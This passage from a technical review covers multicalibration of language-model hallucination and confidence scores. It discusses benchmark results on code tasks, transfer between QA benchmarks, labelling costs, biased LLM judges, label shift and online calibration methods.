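The table gives the average Brier skill over the models. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench, where Campos and colleagues could not extract the code reliably. They tested GCULR and a version that uses linear instead of logistic regression.

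| | LiveCodeBench | MultiPL-E | McEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −31% | −135% | −38% |
| Platt scaling, no groups | 28% | 9% | 12% |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 31% | 8% | 12% |
| GCULR | 52% | −2% | 9% |
| Linear version of GCULR | 59% | 22% | 33% |
| IGHB | 32% | −95% | −7% |
| IGLB | 62% | 16% | 35% |

IGLB and the linear regression beat both ordinary methods in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. IGLB raised the skill by an average of 19 points compared with histogram binning. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 0.37, or 37 points, which seems to come from a single combination, DeepSeek-R1 on McEval.

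The rise from 24% to 76% for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench contributes a lot to the average. Campos and colleagues note that GPT-OSS failed mainly by producing no executable code, and that 91% of its solutions were correct when code was present. A group for short programs would include the empty ones, so part of the gain could come from detecting missing code, which needs no calibration. But this can't explain the whole result. On the Qwen3-Coder outputs that contained code for the same benchmark, IGLB still had a skill of 42%, compared with 28% for histogram binning.

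IGHB did worse than both ordinary methods in seven of the eight combinations. Overfitting is a possible cause, but the tolerance is a more likely one. Campos and colleagues describe the algorithm as using a tolerance of one divided by the number of bins, which is 0.05 with 20 bins. A group with half of all programs could then have a typical gap of 32 points without triggering a patch. For GPT-OSS on MultiPL-E, IGHB changed very little, raising the skill only from −207% to −186%. IGLB's stopping rules do not use a tolerance.

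The programming language was the most useful attribute on McEval. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, for example, the typical gap was 75 points for the raw score, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 after IGLB. For Lua, however, IGLB was no better than Platt scaling. Complexity was the least useful attribute, partly because it overlaps with length.

### Use by companies

Meta reports using multicalibration in production, though not for hallucination scores. Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad is part of hundreds of Meta's machine-learning models and makes more than a million corrected predictions per second. In a comparison across more than 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86.0%. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, written mainly by Amazon researchers, discusses detection "in production settings", but its results come from public benchmarks and it describes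 no deployment.

*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* tests a simpler correction, Platt scaling, on more than 24 million interactions between developers and a code assistant in their editors. The label is whether the developer accepted the suggestion. A single Platt scaling for everyone did not consistently make the confidence score more useful. Corrections fitted to individual developers, which treat each developer as a separate group, could help when there was enough data on the person. The 153 professional developers in the study's design work preferred colours to numbers as a sign of reliability.

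## Do the scores hold up on new kinds of questions?

A correction fitted on labelled answers is guaranteed to work on new answers only if both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Most of the tests described so far meet this condition, because the researchers randomly split one dataset into a part for fitting and a part for testing. Real users may start asking about a new subject or in another language, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

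Detommaso and colleagues add that the guarantee does not hold for adversarially generated prompts. Suppose 1,000 answers score 0.9 and 100 of them are wrong. The score is calibrated, but someone who tries all the questions beforehand can then ask only the 100 that got wrong answers. Every answer will then be wrong, even though the stated risk is 10%. Extra groups help only if they happen to separate those 100 answers from the other 900.

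### Fitting on one benchmark and testing on another

Fedorova and colleagues tested a milder change. They formed the groups and fitted the correction on one of their four benchmarks, then kept everything fixed and scored held-out questions from another. This gives twelve ordered pairs of benchmarks. Qwen3-8B wrote all the answers, and the raw True/False score stayed the same. The table gives Brier scores.

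| Fitted on | Tested on | Raw | Histogram binning | Topic clusters | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
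| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

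Using both kinds of groups beats topic clusters alone in all twelve directions and the raw score in eleven. The exception is the correction fitted on PopQA and used on MMLU, where even the best version is slightly worse than no correction. In that case, topic clusters alone raise the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432, and the typical gap within an MMLU topic grows from 33 to 56 percentage points. In the reverse direction, the clusters also raise the Brier score, from 0.382 to 0.468, but the reasoning groups lower it to 0.245.

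The average Brier score over the twelve directions is 0.317 for the raw score, 0.290 with topic clusters, 0.198 with both kinds of groups and 0.191 with reasoning groups alone. Reasoning groups alone do better than both together in eleven of the twelve directions, but both together do best on the benchmark used for fitting. An operator who expects unfamiliar questions might therefore leave out the topic clusters, but would then lose the guarantee for topics on familiar questions.

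### Why PopQA and MMLU differ so much

Much of the failure comes from the base rates, which are 21% for PopQA and 83% for MMLU. If one gives every answer a constant score c on a benchmark with base rate b, the Brier score is

b(1 − b) + (b − c)²

Predicting PopQA's base rate for every MMLU question gives a mean squared error of 0.139 + 0.387 = 0.526, where the second term is the squared difference between the two datasets' base rates. The topic-corrected score does only somewhat better. Between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which have base rates of 83% and 75%, the second term is only 0.006, and corrections transfer well in both directions.

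Fedorova and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that topics from one benchmark may fit the questions in another poorly. Every question is assigned to at least one cluster, so an MMLU question about organic chemistry has to go into a PopQA cluster, perhaps one for the occupations of famous people. However, histogram binning, which doesn't use clusters, fails about as badly between PopQA and MMLU. Poor clusters are therefore a better explanation for why grouping by topic doesn't fix the problem than for why the problem occurs.

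The ten questions about a reasoning trace mean the same thing on a new benchmark. If a model guesses more often on PopQA than on MMLU, and its traces show this, the reasoning groups capture part of the difference in base rates. But the correction also assumes that traces with the same properties lead to correct answers equally often on both benchmarks, and the remaining error suggests that they don't.

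Fedorova and colleagues expect a similar pattern for safety. The share of unsafe responses probably differs between chemistry trivia and home chemistry projects, but reasoning that mentions possible misuse may be a warning sign in both. They did not test whether safety scores transfer.

The raw score is also a fairly weak baseline. Giving every answer the target benchmark's base rate as its score beats the transferred correction that uses both kinds of groups in five of the twelve directions, and the one that uses topic clusters in eleven. An operator can estimate that base rate to within about five points from 100 labelled answers. A constant score can't identify doubtful answers, but the comparison shows how useful even a few labels from the new setting are.

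### Refitting and the supply of labels

The obvious remedy is to refit the correction on the new kind of question. Fedorova and colleagues found that, with both kinds of groups, fitting on the target benchmark gave a lower Brier score than any transferred correction. On MMLU, the score was 0.112 with the correction fitted on MMLU and 0.269 with the one fitted on PopQA.

Refitting requires new labels. Questions from a company's users don't come with an answer key, as benchmark questions do, so people have to check the answers, and those people may need to be doctors or lawyers.

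This takes many labelled answers when a group is small. Among 5,000 randomly chosen labelled answers, a group that makes up 1% has about 50. If 80% of those are correct, the standard error of the group's accuracy is about 6 percentage points. If the 50 answers are spread evenly over ten score levels, each level has five, and the standard error at each level is about 18 points. The operator can label extra answers from the group, but must then give them less weight when fitting the other groups, because the sample no longer reflects the real mix of questions.

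*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) analyses theoretically how many labelled examples multicalibration needs. Let ε be the largest calibration error in any group, measured as an average absolute gap and weighted by the group's share of the data. In the worst case, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε², because it is enough to estimate the base rate and use it as the score for every answer. For an error of 0.05, ignoring constants, multicalibration needs 8,000 examples and ordinary calibration needs 400.

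With a fixed list of groups, the rate is again 1/ε², because one can estimate accuracy separately for each combination of group memberships. But ten yes-or-no groups have up to 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own examples. The method that achieves the 1/ε³ rate also draws its scores partly at random, so the same answer could receive two different scores, which would be awkward if users see them. The 2018 algorithm is not random, but the guarantee the paper derives for it from earlier results is only about 1/ε⁷.

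### When another model supplies the labels

Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model could judge the answers when only the labels are missing, but they advise caution because its judgements may differ from people's. For multicalibration, the main danger is a judge that makes different errors in different groups. In this invented example, the true accuracy is the same in both subjects.

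| | Medicine | History |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 40% | 5% |
| Correct answers that the judge rejects | 0% | 5% |
| Answers that the judge marks correct | 82% | 68% |

The medicine figure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If every answer had a raw score of 0.7, the score would be right in both groups. Multicalibration with the judge's labels would change it to 0.82 for medicine and 0.68 for history, creating a 12-point error in medicine, where overconfidence may do the most harm. A test on held-out answers would not reveal the error if the same judge labelled them, because the scores would match its labels perfectly.

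A correction without groups would do less damage here. It would move all the scores to the average of the two figures, 0.75 if the groups are equally large. Finer groups let the correction fit both the judge's errors and the model's more closely.

The operator can reduce the problem by having people check some of the judged answers. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error on the checked answers and subtracts it from the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge marks 82% of 2,000 medical answers correct, and people check 100 of the 2,000. If the judge accepts 12 of those 100 that people reject and makes no other errors, the corrected estimate is 82% − 12% = 70%. Adding the judge's labels lowers the standard error to about 3.4 points, from 4.6 with the 100 human labels alone. The operator still needs human labels in each important group.

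*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that this method assumes the checked answers come from the same distribution as the rest, and that whether a person completes a rating does not depend on the person or the text. If doctors skip the answers that are hardest to verify, the checked sample will probably make the judge look more reliable than it is. Neither main study fits a correction to a judge's labels. Manggala and colleagues used labels from language models, as did Liu and Wu, but both groups also tested against those labels, so we can't tell from their results how much the judges' errors mattered.

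### Adjusting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the operator may not need to refit everything. Under label shift, correct answers look like earlier correct answers and wrong ones like earlier wrong ones, but their proportions differ. One can then add the same amount to every score on the logit scale:

logit f_new(x) = logit f(x) + logit b_new − logit b_old

The shift from PopQA to MMLU is about 2.9, so a score of 0.2 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models for fast decisions, gives an example in which the base rate rises to 35% and the old scores become too low. It warns that calibration tends to get worse faster than accuracy when the data change.

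Fedorova and colleagues did not try this adjustment in their transfer test. It would probably remove much of the average error between PopQA and MMLU, but PopQA uses short answers and MMLU uses multiple choice, so correct answers are unlikely to have the same pattern of scores on both. The adjustment also applies the same shift to every group, so errors would remain if accuracy rose in medicine and fell in history.

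### Online multicalibration

Online methods update the correction after each labelled answer instead of waiting for a complete calibration set. Fedorova and colleagues suggest them for operators who have no calibration set but collect answers as people use the model.

*Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) describes an algorithm that works for any sequence of questions and outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. For each group and score level, it keeps a running total of the differences between score and outcome. For each new answer, it computes a probability distribution over scores that ensures these totals can grow only slowly, whatever the outcome, and draws a score at random from that distribution. The randomness is necessary because an adversary who knew the next score exactly could choose a wrong answer whenever the score was above ½ and a correct one whenever it was below.

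Protection against an adversary is an advantage over a correction fitted once. But the guarantee applies to the average error over the whole sequence, so an attack can succeed many times before the scores adjust. The guarantee also requires a correct label for each answer, and most chatbot users never report whether an answer was right.

The total calibration error of the best algorithms grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T answers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average error is 0.1 after a thousand labelled answers and 0.01 after a million. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

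Ordinary use may be easier than the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) studies sequences in which the base rate changes only occasionally and stays constant in between. A chatbot whose questions change with each product launch might fit this description. With J constant periods and no groups, the total error over T answers grows roughly as √(JT). For four periods and a million answers, the average error would be about 0.002 instead of 0.01. A more general theorem covers groups.

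These are theoretical results, and there appears to be no published test of online multicalibration on hallucination scores. The nearest evidence comes from *MARGIN* (2026), which tests online calibration of language models' confidence after a change of task. When the questions changed from science and technology subjects in MMLU to business questions in MMLU-Pro, MARGIN's method had an ECE of 2.9%, compared with 18.7% for the raw confidence. Online Platt scaling reached 3.2%, and the difference between the two online methods was inconclusive. On two changes to a harder set of coding problems, MARGIN's method beat online Platt scaling by 2.3 and 1.5 points, but its ECE was still about 12% to 13%. The results suggest that updating helps a great deal after a change, at least for overall calibration.

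### Adapting without correctness labels

Other methods try to avoid using labels. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), a detector detects changes in the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. After a change, the method compares the model's stated confidence with its True/False score for the same answer, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring the stated confidence closer to that score. This can only work as well as the True/False score does on the new questions, and for Qwen3-8B that score did worse than a constant.

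*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement instead of correctness labels, and tests its method on new languages and tasks. In eight experiments with maths problems, the method was fitted on one set of languages, such as Romance languages, and tested on the others. It had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when transferred between maths datasets. Neither the method nor the variant is a form of multicalibration.

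### Which changes can groups absorb?

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the probability of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. Multicalibration offers some protection against this without new labels. Kim, Kern and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Universal adaptability* (2022) for estimating averages in new populations, for example when researchers use medical data from one hospital to draw conclusions about patients at another.

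The reason is short. Let w(x) be how many times more common x is in the new data than in the old. The average error on the new data is then an average over the old data, weighted by w:

E_new[ Y − f(X) ] = E_old[ w(X) (Y − f(X)) ]

If w is a weighted sum of the group functions, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the terms E_old[ g(X)(Y − f(X)) ]. Multicalibration makes each of these terms zero, as does the weaker condition of group-conditional unbiasedness, so the average score on the new data is correct.

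In the earlier example, the model gets 95% of state capitals and 65% of citations right. Suppose citations grow from half of all questions to 90%. Overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.68. A constant score of 0.8, calibrated on the old mix, is now 12 points too high. Separate scores of 0.65 for citations and 0.95 for capitals are still right for each kind of question, and they average 0.68 on the new mix.

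The standard alternative is to weight the old labelled examples so that they resemble the new population. This requires estimating new weights for every new population, whereas one multicalibrated predictor can serve many. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory from averages to multicalibration itself. It also cites work, not on hallucination scores, in which multicalibrated predictors did at least as well as weighting.

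The protection depends on which groups the correction uses. If it puts all citations in one group and they shift from mathematics to law, the mix inside that group changes and the scores can be wrong again. The weights also exist only if every kind of new question occurred in the old data. For topics, the move from PopQA to MMLU breaks this condition, since PopQA contains nothing like a chemistry exam. The theory therefore applies better to a chatbot that starts to receive more medical questions than to one that receives them for the first time.

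The result also does not cover concept shift, in which the probability of a correct answer to the same question changes. This can happen when an election makes a stored fact outdated or when the operator installs a new version of the model. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to concept shift by defining groups on the outcome as well as the input. But an operator cannot use these groups, because membership depends on whether the answer is correct.
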